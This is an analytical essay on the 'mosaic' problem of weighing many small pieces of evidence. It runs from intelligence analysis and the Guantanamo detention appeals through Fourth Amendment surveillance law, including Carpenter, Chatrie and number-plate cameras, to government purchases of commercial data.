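Heuer criticized the mosaic metaphor in the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). Agencies used it to justify large collection systems, but Heuer pointed out that analysts commonly find pieces that fit many pictures. They usually form a picture first and then select pieces to match it. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends at least as much on the analyst's beliefs about how the subject works as on the number of pieces.

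Heuer thought a better comparison was with a doctor, who sees some symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could cause them, and orders tests to tell those illnesses apart. A test that would give the same result for every likely illness is useless, however accurate it is. He cited research in which medical students who stressed thorough collection of information made less accurate diagnoses than average. Thoroughness may not have been the cause, since weaker students may collect everything because they don't know what to look for.

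The mosaic metaphor fits some intelligence work. Analysts largely agree on how to judge whether an army division is ready for combat, so if they get it wrong, the likely cause is missing or false data. They have no agreed method for judging the politics of a foreign country, and two analysts with the same reports may reach opposite conclusions.

Heuer's main evidence was an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic described in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to a finance research group. Slovic showed eight expert horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts about a horse and its past races, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each expert chose the 5 facts he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The experts then predicted the first five finishers in 40 real races, with the horses' names removed, using each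 of the four sets of facts.

With five facts, the eight handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, in fields of ten horses, and expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40 facts, they were still right 17% of the time but expected to be right more than 30% of the time, according to *Additional information*, a chapter of online notes on decision-making. Three of the eight became less accurate as they learned more, two improved and three stayed about the same. In an extract posted online by Big Al (2020) in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic adds that when the experts judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more if they had more information.

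The experiment was small. Eight people and 40 races give 320 predictions at each level, so ten more correct winners would have raised the average by only three percentage points, and chance could easily hide a gain of that size. The experts had also put the facts they trusted most first, so the later ones had less to add. But an agency that already holds the obvious records and wants the rest is in a similar position. And even if the experiment missed a small gain in accuracy, that gain would be much too small to explain the rise in confidence.

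Stuart Oskamp had found the same pattern in 1965, when he gave people a psychological case file in four parts and asked them 25 questions about its subject. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that after the first part they got 26% right and put their confidence at 33%. As they read on, their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

One reason may be that people use less of the information than they think. Heuer describes studies in which experts such as stock analysts judged dozens of cases and then explained how they had weighed each factor. A statistical model based on their decisions described their method more accurately than they did, and it showed that they relied on a few factors. An analyst who believes that forty reports support a conclusion may have used only three or four of them.

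Other experiments found that more information helps. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, people with more information made better predictions and were less overconfident, partly because they gave wider ranges. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who gathered more information performed better and tended to be more open-minded. Its conclusion applies only to the extent that the available information predicts the outcome. The handicappers' last twenty facts apparently added very little predictive value to the first five. So more information doesn't reliably make judgments more or less accurate, and an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether the latest piece helped.

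### Signals, noise and questions without answers

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter came to a similar view of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. *Pearl Harbor*, a review from the CIA's files, quotes her 1962 book, in which she wrote that American intelligence had failed, but "not for want of the relevant materials." In her view, the United States had never had so complete a picture of an enemy.

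Wohlstetter used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. Some of the noise in 1941 was accurate. Many clues correctly pointed to a Japanese attack on Southeast Asia, but they drew attention away from Hawaii. After 7 December, anyone could pick out the messages that mattered because they knew to look for signs of an attack on Hawaii.

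An extra report can make a signal harder to find, and the absence of a report can be a signal. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modeled how an analyst should update the chances of an attack as clues arrive and decide when to raise the alarm. They applied the model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. They also found that a warning could have been worthwhile even though each possible attack was fairly unlikely. If an alert would prevent a loss 100 times as large as the disruption it causes, it is worth issuing whenever the chance of attack is above 1%. But Blum and Paté-Cornell knew why the fleet had gone quiet, while an analyst in 1941 had to choose among dozens of possible explanations.

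Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, divided intelligence questions into puzzles and mysteries. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, his example of a puzzle is the number of Soviet missiles. It had a definite answer, and billions of dollars' worth of satellites and other collection systems could help find it. A mystery has no definite answer yet because it depends on things that have not happened, including what people will decide. An analyst can only identify the factors that matter and estimate how they may interact. *Review of Sensemaking* (2022) quotes Treverton's advice to give a best estimate, perhaps with alternative scenarios to test how much it depends on critical factors.

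The distinction explains why collecting more information sometimes can't help, but Treverton applies it too broadly. He calls the September 11 plot a mystery until the hijackers boarded their planes. Their plan could have changed until that morning, but Nawaf al-Hazmi's address was a definite fact, listed in the San Diego phone book.

Treverton's example of Iraq is more useful. American intelligence agencies treated the question of whether Saddam Hussein had nuclear or chemical weapons as a puzzle and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that analysts should have asked whether Saddam feared his neighbours more than the United States, and might therefore boast of weapons he didn't have. Strictly, the question was a puzzle, since Saddam either had the weapons or didn't. But a ruler who is hiding weapons and one who wants his neighbours to think he has them can behave in much the same way. Many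 more reports of that behaviour would have made analysts more confident without helping them distinguish between the two.

### Two rulings by Judge Kessler

Judges faced the same problem after 2008, when the Supreme Court confirmed that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. The trial judges required the government to show that a prisoner was more likely than not to have been part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force. The government's evidence was mainly intelligence reports, and its lawyers asked the judges to consider it as a whole.

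In May 2009, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Ahmed v. Obama* on the detention of a man the United States had held since he was a teenager. She accepted that intelligence analysts commonly build mosaics, but said a mosaic was "only as persuasive as the tiles which compose it" and the glue between them. She refused to presume that the government's evidence was accurate. SCOTUSblog reported that she counted six tiles in the government's case and rejected them all.

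She had good reason to look at the witnesses first. She dismissed the testimony of four of them, according to Common Dreams (2009). One of the four had accused a number of detainees. The government had questioned many of his accusations, and another judge had already rejected his word in a different prisoner's case.

Three months later, in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2009), Kessler ordered the release of Mohammed Al-Adahi from her bench on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. This time most of the facts were not in doubt. Al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard, had travelled to Afghanistan in the summer of 2001 with his sister, who was marrying a close associate of Osama bin Laden. Bin Laden hosted the wedding party and summoned Al-Adahi again a few days later. Al-Adahi then stayed at a guesthouse for al-Qaeda recruits and trained at the group's Al Farouq camp for seven to ten days until,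 he said, the instructors expelled him for smoking. Pakistani authorities captured him on a bus carrying wounded fighters. He denied ever belonging to al-Qaeda.

Kessler considered these facts one at a time and found that the ties to bin Laden could not prove membership, and that neither the guesthouse stay nor the training was enough by itself. The appeals court unanimously reversed her. In *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, Judge A. Raymond Randolph (2010) wrote that she had thrown out each fact because it didn't settle the case, then judged the next as if the last did not exist. He blamed a failure to understand conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. For example, a person picked at random from the phone book is unlikely to weigh more than 250 pounds, but the chance is much higher if we know the person is over six feet four.

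Part of the disagreement was about the law. According to Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016), Kessler had asked whether Al-Adahi took and carried out orders within al-Qaeda's command structure, but the appeals court had since replaced that test with the looser question of whether someone was "part of" the group. Evidence about a wedding party would naturally seem irrelevant under Kessler's test.

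### Reliability and independence

Randolph was right about how to weigh proven facts, because independent clues that are each too weak to decide a case can be enough together. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a prisoner belonged to al-Qaeda, then receives five reports against him.

| Where the five reports come from | Chance that he was a member |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources, each report three times as likely if he was a member | 96% |
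| One such source, whose story the other four repeat | 25% |
| Informants who would accuse anyone | 10% |

A judge who considers the independent reports one at a time finds a 25% chance of membership each time, rejects all five and frees a man who is almost certainly a member. Judging reports separately does no harm in the other two rows, because those reports don't justify detention even together. The accusations from the witness who named so many detainees belong near the bottom row, so Kessler's approach suited the evidence in *Ahmed* much better than the evidence against Al-Adahi.

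Even a moderately unreliable source can turn strong evidence into weak evidence. Say that half of al-Qaeda's members had attended a training camp but only 1% of other prisoners had. Proof of attendance would multiply the odds of membership by 50. Now suppose the judge has only an informant, who reports attendance for 90% of the men who did attend and for 10% of those who didn't. His report multiplies the odds by

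(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 4.6.

His report has lost most of its value because so many of the people he names were never at a camp. If he would name 90% of all prisoners, whether or not they had attended one, the report is worth nothing.

Randolph's phone-book example is a poor guide to independence. He emphasised that one fact can make another more likely, as being tall makes a man more likely to be heavy, but the second fact usually adds less when the two are related in this way. A scout looking for basketball players learns a lot from a man's height and little more from his weight.

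Al-Adahi's sister's marriage could explain his trip, his stay with her husband and his seat next to bin Laden at the party. It might also explain how he knew so much about bin Laden's bodyguards, some of whom came from his home town. One innocent cause could therefore account for all four facts. It explains much less well why he went to the recruits' guesthouse and then to the camp. Those two facts also overlap, because recruits waited at the guesthouse before training. But the camp was strong evidence by itself, and the appeals court had already suggested in an earlier case that attending one was close to conclusive. The government could probably have won without the weak items, so the case hardly tested whether weak items are enough.

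One of those items was a Casio watch, a model the American military had linked to al-Qaeda. Kessler dismissed it because such watches were common, even in Afghanistan. Randolph replied that this one belonged to a man who had met bin Laden and trained at a camp. But those facts can't show how much more often al-Qaeda members wore the watch than other men did, and Randolph gave no figures. If they wore it no more often, it wasn't evidence against anybody.

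Heuer's warning about forming the picture first applies here too. Al-Adahi's short stay at the camp fits the account that the instructors threw him out, and it also fits the government's theory that an army veteran needed little training. Randolph preferred the second account, partly because Al-Adahi left unharmed and there was evidence that the camp beat trainees it expelled. Looking for a fact that one story explains better is a proper way to choose between them. Randolph's point that al-Qaeda taught its members to lie under questioning is weaker. Members and innocent men will both deny membership, so a denial alone can't tell them apart. Al-Adahi's four versions of a motorcycle accident are better evidence, because a man with nothing to hide has less reason to keep changing his story.

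The appeals court soon applied the same approach to a prisoner who had not admitted staying at a training camp. In *Uthman v. Obama* (2011), as Brookings recounts, the trial judge had accepted that the prisoner studied at a school where others were recruited to fight, took money from a supporter of jihad, and travelled by a route that recruits also used. The judge had also accepted that he appeared at two al-Qaeda guesthouses and was with al-Qaeda members near Tora Bora after the battle there. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the prisoner might be an innocent man who kept turning up in extraordinary places, "a kind of Forrest Gump," but was far more likely to be a member of al-Qaeda. This argument from coincidence is strong when each fact needs its own innocent explanation. The school, the money and the route may not need separate explanations, since a student and a recruit from the same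 community could share all three. His presence at the guesthouses and near Tora Bora is much harder to explain that way.

### Allegations that nobody has proved

Both appeals concerned facts that the trial judge had accepted or nobody had contested. Brookings pointed out that the appeals left open the harder question of whether a judge may count an allegation that is probably false. In another case, *Bensayah*, the court had said that two pieces of evidence, each unreliable alone, might sometimes corroborate each other.

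Judges can be right to weigh weak allegations together. Suppose there are three allegations, each with a 40% chance of being true, and any one of them would prove membership. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A judge who discards every allegation below 50% would ignore all three. But if they all come from one informant, who is either truthful about all of them or lying about all of them, the chance stays at 40%.

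Judging pieces separately can also favour the government. Suppose its case requires that the prisoner went to a camp, took orders there and later carried them out, and each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it. A judge who treats each step as proven because it passes 50% will approve the detention, even though the chance that all three are true is only 0.7³, or 34%. The judge has to know whether each piece supports the conclusion on its own or the conclusion requires all of them.

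In *Latif v. Obama*, Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, sent back an order releasing Adnan Latif, partly because the trial judge had taken an "unduly atomized" view of the evidence. She also held that the judge should have given an official government record a presumption of regularity, which means presuming that officials made it properly. Judge David Tatel dissented, although he had written an earlier opinion telling trial judges to view evidence collectively. His two opinions are compatible, because the record was the government's key evidence, and viewing the evidence collectively can't establish whether that record is accurate.

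## When does collecting facts about a person become a search?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so its protection depends on what counts as a search. Police usually need a warrant to carry one out. A judge can issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant must describe the search specifically. If what the police do isn't a search, the amendment doesn't require them to have any reason for it. American courts long judged each police action separately, but since 2010 some judges have considered what all the observations reveal together.

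### One item at a time

Under the modern test, which comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In that case, FBI agents had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth with a device attached to the outside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though nobody had entered the booth.

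The Court soon decided that people have no such expectation about most of what they hand to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant. The Court allowed this because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning, now called the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers people dial.

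The Court treated public movements in much the same way. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, since anyone on the road could have seen the car. The defendant warned that this would permit constant surveillance of any citizen. The justices replied that different principles might apply if police adopted dragnet methods of that kind.

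Under these rules, the amount of information collected made no difference. A thousand car journeys were as unprotected as one, and ten years of bank records were treated the same as a single cheque.

### Four weeks of driving

The D.C. Circuit broke with this approach in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements around the clock for four weeks. The court reasoned that Jones had not exposed the whole month of movements to the public, because a stranger might see any one journey but almost nobody would see them all. It added that the whole month reveals things that no single journey does, and gave the example of visits that together suggest a pregnancy.

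The argument about strangers and the argument about habits can lead to different results. Someone who drives only to work and back reveals almost nothing new in the fourth week, but no stranger would have followed the car for even the first.

The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and ruled unanimously for Jones. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the police having physically attached the tracker to the Jeep. Five justices, in two other opinions, thought that long-term tracking could be a search even without physical contact. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that people don't expect the police to record a car's every movement for long, because before GPS it would have cost too much. (Lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity.) He didn't say how long was too long, only that four weeks "surely" was, and Scalia objected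 that this was unexplained. Sonia Sotomayor thought that even short monitoring could reveal a great deal, and she also questioned the third-party doctrine.

### How long is too long?

Orin Kerr, then a law professor at George Washington University, made the best-known case against the new approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He accepted that the approach reflected legitimate concerns, but he thought courts should keep judging police conduct step by step because the new approach raised questions they could not answer well.

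If four weeks of tracking is a search and one day is not, a court has to draw a line between them, and the theory doesn't specify where. The court must also decide which methods to count together. Suppose detectives follow a man on foot for five days, track his car for ten and then obtain two weeks of his phone records. A judge could add up all three, or treat each as too short to be a search. The judge would also have to decide whether to include what another police force collected.

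Officers also need to know in advance whether their tracking will count as a search. If tracking becomes a search after seven days, an officer who starts on a Monday is conducting a search by the following week without doing anything different. A judge must then decide whether to exclude all the evidence or only what was collected after the seventh day. Kerr expected technology to change faster than courts could settle these questions.

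These objections concern whether judges can apply the theory, and they would stand even if a month of tracking revealed everything about a person. One reply is that courts already draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as the Supreme Court's general rule that a judge must review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours. Alito advised uncertain officers to get a warrant. That works for officers who already have probable cause, but police often track people to find it.

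*When Enough is Enough*, a law article on location tracking and machine learning, offered a way to answer Scalia's complaint. Software can estimate someone's age, occupation and marital status from a record of their movements, so researchers can measure how much data it needs rather than guess. But the estimates probably improve gradually as data accumulate, and a judge would still have to decide how accurate they must be before collecting the data counts as a search.

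### Phone masts and camera planes

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court accepted much of what the five justices had suggested in *Jones*. Police investigating a series of robberies obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. One company's records covered 127 days and located him 101 times a day on average, each time to within an area between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because nobody can easily live without a phone and a phone creates these records automatically. But it decided only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be one.

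Lower courts disagreed about what this meant. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) discusses Kerr's observation that some had accepted the mosaic theory and others had rejected it. *Carpenter* also suggested a better answer to Kerr, which was to look at the nature of the information instead of the amount. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of later decisions, found that many courts were doing this. This approach lets them draw a clear line for each type of data, since an officer can tell in advance whether a request is for phone locations. But *Carpenter* itself had also considered the amount, by counting the days of data.

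The Fourth Circuit took the argument further in a case about aerial surveillance of Baltimore. In 2020 the city's police hired a company to fly camera planes in daylight, photographing about 90% of the city once a second. Each person appeared as a dot. Analysts could follow a dot to or from a crime scene, then use street cameras and number-plate readers to help identify the person. The police said nobody could be identified from the pictures, and that the tracks were short because the planes didn't fly at night.

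In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court ruled by eight votes to seven that using these pictures to follow people was a search. The majority reasoned that people's movements are so habitual that a few points are usually enough to identify them, and that police could connect tracks from different days with information they already had. The judges thus answered Kerr's question about which methods count together by considering what police could infer from the pictures combined with other sources. This is a realistic account of how a mosaic forms. Its drawback is that whether a photograph counts as a search may depend on how many other cameras a town has.

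### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Surveillance footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but police couldn't identify him. They turned to Google, whose Location History service recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes. They used a "geofence" warrant, which starts with a place and a time and works back to the people who were there. It had three steps:

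1. Google supplied the locations of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period, without names. There were 19.
2. Police chose nine of those phones, and Google showed where each had been over two hours, inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three, and Google identified their users.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

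The procedure resembles Poindexter's privacy appliance, except that his analyst would have had to persuade a legal authority before seeing any names. The Virginia police had one warrant for all three steps, and that warrant set no criteria for choosing the phones. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones and cut the list only because Google insisted.

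In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Location History data from Google was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found this data even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It located a phone to within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have relied on property law, because Google's terms described the records as the user's own information and let users edit or delete them.

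The government mainly argued that collecting only two hours of data didn't count as a search. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't reveal the reason for the visit. This argument again used the mosaic premise in the government's favour, since if only the pattern is private, the police are free to collect individual pieces of data.

Kagan answered that some single facts are private on their own, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a by-the-hour motel. She added that the Court had never required a minimum amount of information. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation in *Katz*. She also argued that a time limit does little to restrain police who can use hindsight to pick the hours they want from a complete record.

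She also thought a limit would be unworkable. If police could have six hours without a warrant, they might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. State and federal investigators might each claim six hours.

The Court rejected the third-party argument too. The government said that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, whereas phones automatically create the kind of records at issue in *Carpenter*. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves turning on some service, such as email or a calendar, and she didn't think they gave up their privacy each time.

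Alito, whose 2012 opinion had made duration important, dissented. He thought that two hours of location data centred on a public building could not reveal all of anyone's movements. He added that most Google account holders had never turned on Location History, so it was not unavoidable. He accepted that a time limit would be awkward to draw, but argued that *Carpenter* had made such limits inevitable.

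Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, arguing that Chatrie probably had too little control over the records and had chosen to create them. But in one of the brief's headings, he urged the Court not to rely on the short period involved. Kerr, the mosaic theory's leading critic, therefore agreed with the majority that the number of hours should not decide whether there had been a search.

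The ruling may not help Chatrie. The justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if it wasn't, courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant.

### A mosaic without a threshold

Kagan's opinion uses the mosaic argument to explain why location records need protection, but not to decide how much of them police may take. The comparison with the rug in the hallway doesn't fully justify treating those questions differently. A house is protected even if its contents would reveal nothing, but phone records are protected because a complete set reveals so much, so it isn't obvious that a small part of the set should be protected too. Following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two might have revealed exactly the same facts as having an officer follow him for just as long, and Gorsuch asked why only the digital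 version was a search.

Kagan's point about hindsight is the best answer. An officer who follows a man must choose him beforehand and will probably watch him run errands. A year contains 4,380 two-hour periods, and police with a complete record can wait until they know which one matters. Because they already know when and where the crime took place, they learn far more from a few points on a map than they would from a randomly chosen afternoon. The fact that they took only two hours of data from a large database is therefore a poor measure of what the database lets them learn.

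For phone locations, this settles Kerr's question about length. Police know before they request the data that they generally need a warrant, however short the period, unless there is an emergency. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. That may be right if the theory means that collecting data becomes a search only once police have enough of it. But judges still have to decide which other databases are revealing enough to protect, and they can hardly do that without considering what the contents would reveal when combined. Instead of counting hours of phone data, they have to judge how complete a database is, which can be just as hard.

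### Number-plate cameras

Judges have already faced that problem with automatic number-plate readers, such as Flock's cameras. Before *Chatrie*, most courts had found that storing the pictures or looking up a car was not a search. *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), a January ruling for the city of Norfolk, Virginia, described the decisions as almost uniform but acknowledged that several federal judges had recently taken a different approach. The plaintiffs have appealed.

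In September, a federal court in California issued the first ruling after *Chatrie* that Kerr knew of. According to his article in Reason, *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (2026), police investigating two kidnappings had obtained four photographs from one city's cameras and four from another's. The court found no search because the photographs could not provide a detailed log of the defendant's movements or reveal his associations.

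On 1 October Judge Sara Hill reached a different result in Oklahoma. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a sheriff's deputy saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signalling and looked it up because it had a California plate. The national database showed him about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels and found a large amount of methamphetamine. Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She acknowledged that the cameras reveal less than a phone does, but objected that police could record people's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose.

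In late November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis relied on the older principle that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their journeys.

The number of recorded locations doesn't explain these results.

| Case | Source of the data | Locations police obtained | Search? |
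|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone masts | About 12,800 over 127 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google Location History | About 60 over two hours, at the usual rate | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Number-plate cameras | About 50 over a month | Yes |
| California | Number-plate cameras | Eight photographs | No |

Police obtained fifty locations for Kyle's car in a month, roughly as many as Google would usually have recorded for Chatrie's phone in two hours. Kyle's records showed long-distance travel, while Chatrie's phone records could have shown him entering a building. Each set contains information the other lacks, so a court can't rank them by counting locations.

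Both sides can find support in *Chatrie*. Kagan distinguished the beeper in *Knotts* partly because it had followed a car on public roads, whereas Location History followed people indoors. Number-plate cameras, like the beeper, watch only roads. But she also relied on the opinions in *Jones*, where the tracker had followed a car on public roads, and she rejected the idea that a small request is exempt. If the completeness of the database is what matters, the California court should have given less weight to the small number of photographs and more to how many cameras police could search. Hill's emphasis on a month of tracking also reopens the question of duration, which *Chatrie* avoided for phones.

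In a lecture summarised in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr argued that there are only two coherent choices: looking up a car is always a search or, on public roads, never one. If the rule depended on how many cameras a town had, police could stay just below the limit. A rule against combining data from different cameras would be hard to apply. These are strong objections to a precise numerical limit, but the court in *Chatrie* treated phone records differently from a beeper because the records revealed so much more. A court could similarly treat every lookup in a dense national network as a search, but not lookups in a single town's few cameras, although police would not always know which rule applied.

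Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the recent federal and state rulings as a sign that using these cameras without a warrant is unconstitutional. The Alabama decision, two weeks later, shows that judges had not settled the question. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments about the cameras in July, and its ruling will carry more weight than any of the trial judges' decisions.

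### Other records

*Chatrie* probably covers location data from many other apps. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' locations so they can find shops and order drinks. Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

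The Court did not decide whether any geofence warrant can be valid. Chatrie argued that such a warrant makes the company search the records of hundreds of millions of users to find a few, like a warrant to open every safe-deposit box in a bank. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that this argument would also threaten warrants for the names of people who searched Google for a particular poison. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already called geofence warrants unconstitutional general warrants. Smalley reports that in August a federal judge in Mississippi applied similar reasoning to "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of every phone that connected to a particular mast.

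The rule for bank records is harder to explain. Alito observed that card payments reveal donations, medical visits and much else, and that cards are about as hard to live without as phones. By the mosaic argument, years of payments deserve at least as much protection as two hours of movements, but under *Miller* police can still obtain them without a warrant. Kagan distinguished bank records as more limited and more truly shared with the company. That distinction was easier to believe in 1976, when banks mostly held cheques and deposit slips, than it is now that people pay by card for a coffee or a bus ride.

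*When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026) argues that the decision dramatically reduces the third-party doctrine, while Just Security describes it as a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The Court's holding supports the narrower reading because it concerns only phone locations, but its reasoning could apply to much more, including search and shopping histories. Even then, a rule about what data police may demand from a company doesn't settle what data they may buy.

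## What follows when assembling the pieces becomes cheap?

Facts that anyone can legally look up may be so scattered that hardly anyone does. Alito relied on this practical obscurity in *Jones*. It decreases whenever the facts become easier to gather, even if the law stays the same.

### A criminal record made of public facts

The Supreme Court recognised practical obscurity in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The FBI keeps criminal records, known as rap sheets, on millions of people. It compiles them from information supplied by local, state and federal agencies, and they list arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee wanted the rap sheets of the Medico brothers, whose Pennsylvania company had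 alleged ties to organised crime and a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the rap sheet of Charles, the last one living, according to the Reporters Committee.

The correspondent could have found arrest information at local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, but he would have had to work out which courthouses to visit and search each one. The Court ruled unanimously for the FBI, holding that a person has a privacy interest in a collection of such details even if each is public somewhere. It also took a narrow view of the public interest in disclosure, as Schulz explains in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. That interest depended on whether a record would shed light on the government's own conduct,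 and Charles Medico's arrest record would mostly have revealed information about him.

The harm in this case comes from aggregation rather than inference. Nobody needed to deduce anything from the FBI's rap sheet, and an arrest for theft is just as embarrassing in a courthouse file. The rap sheet does more harm because many more people would read it.

Practical obscurity protects people unevenly, since a company that can pay private investigators can overcome it more easily than a reporter can. The ruling also limited only what the public could get from the FBI. It did not stop the FBI from compiling rap sheets, so it offers little help to someone who fears that the government itself will assemble the pieces.

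### What it costs to follow someone

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani tried to measure practical obscurity in dollars. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), they estimated the hourly cost of the tracking methods in *Jones*, *Knotts* and *Karo*, another beeper case. They proposed a rule, summarised on Soltani's website, that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

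To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that secretly following a car takes five officers who each cost $50 an hour, and that buying and fitting a GPS tracker costs $240 in total.

| Length of tracking | Officers, per hour | Tracker, per hour | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $250 | $240 | About the same |
| One day | $250 | $10 | 25 |
| 28 days | $250 | $0.36 | 700 |

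The rule explains why four weeks of GPS tracking seemed so different from ordinary police work, and it gives judges something to calculate. But in this example the tracker becomes ten times cheaper only after about ten hours, so the rule again raises the question of how long tracking can last before it is too long.

Judges would also have to choose a baseline for judging a new technique. If each method costs half as much as the one before, four improvements make tracking sixteen times cheaper, yet no single step comes close to a factor of ten. Judges could avoid this by always comparing with officers on foot or in cars, but then almost any electronic method would fail the test.

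### Buying the pieces

Police have to attach a tracker to a particular car, but phone apps already collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell that data. Personal data that anyone can buy, including a government, is called commercially available information. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic* cites a report by the news site 404 Media that the Department of Homeland Security was buying location data derived from advertisements in phone apps. *Carpenter* limits what police can demand from a phone company without a warrant, but it did not address purchases, and agencies have kept buying data.

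In January 2022 a panel of advisers reported on these purchases to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The director's office (ODNI) released a partly declassified version of the report in June 2023. The panel found that the agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of commercial data, according to *ODNI Report Reveals ‘Significant’ Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* (Pompilio, 2023). It wrote that the data covered nearly everyone and were as sensitive as information that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, "only through targeted (and predicated) collection" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). "Predicated" means that an agency had to have a reason to look at the person, whereas an agency that buys data on everyone gets the information first and can look for a reason later.

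The panel also found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying, what types they had or what they were doing with them (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). Without this information, neither the agencies nor their critics can show whether the purchases justified the harm to privacy.

When ODNI published a policy framework in May 2024, it also made a mosaic argument. In the accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) warned that data "often perceived as not especially sensitive on its own" could raise significant privacy concerns in the aggregate as analytic tools improved. The framework told agencies to identify their more sensitive purchases and protect them better, but it did not require them to get a warrant.

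In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but it did not become law. In March 2026 Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) still described a lack of federal limits on what the government could do with commercial data, and in September EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) accused Congress of abdicating its responsibility to pass privacy safeguards.

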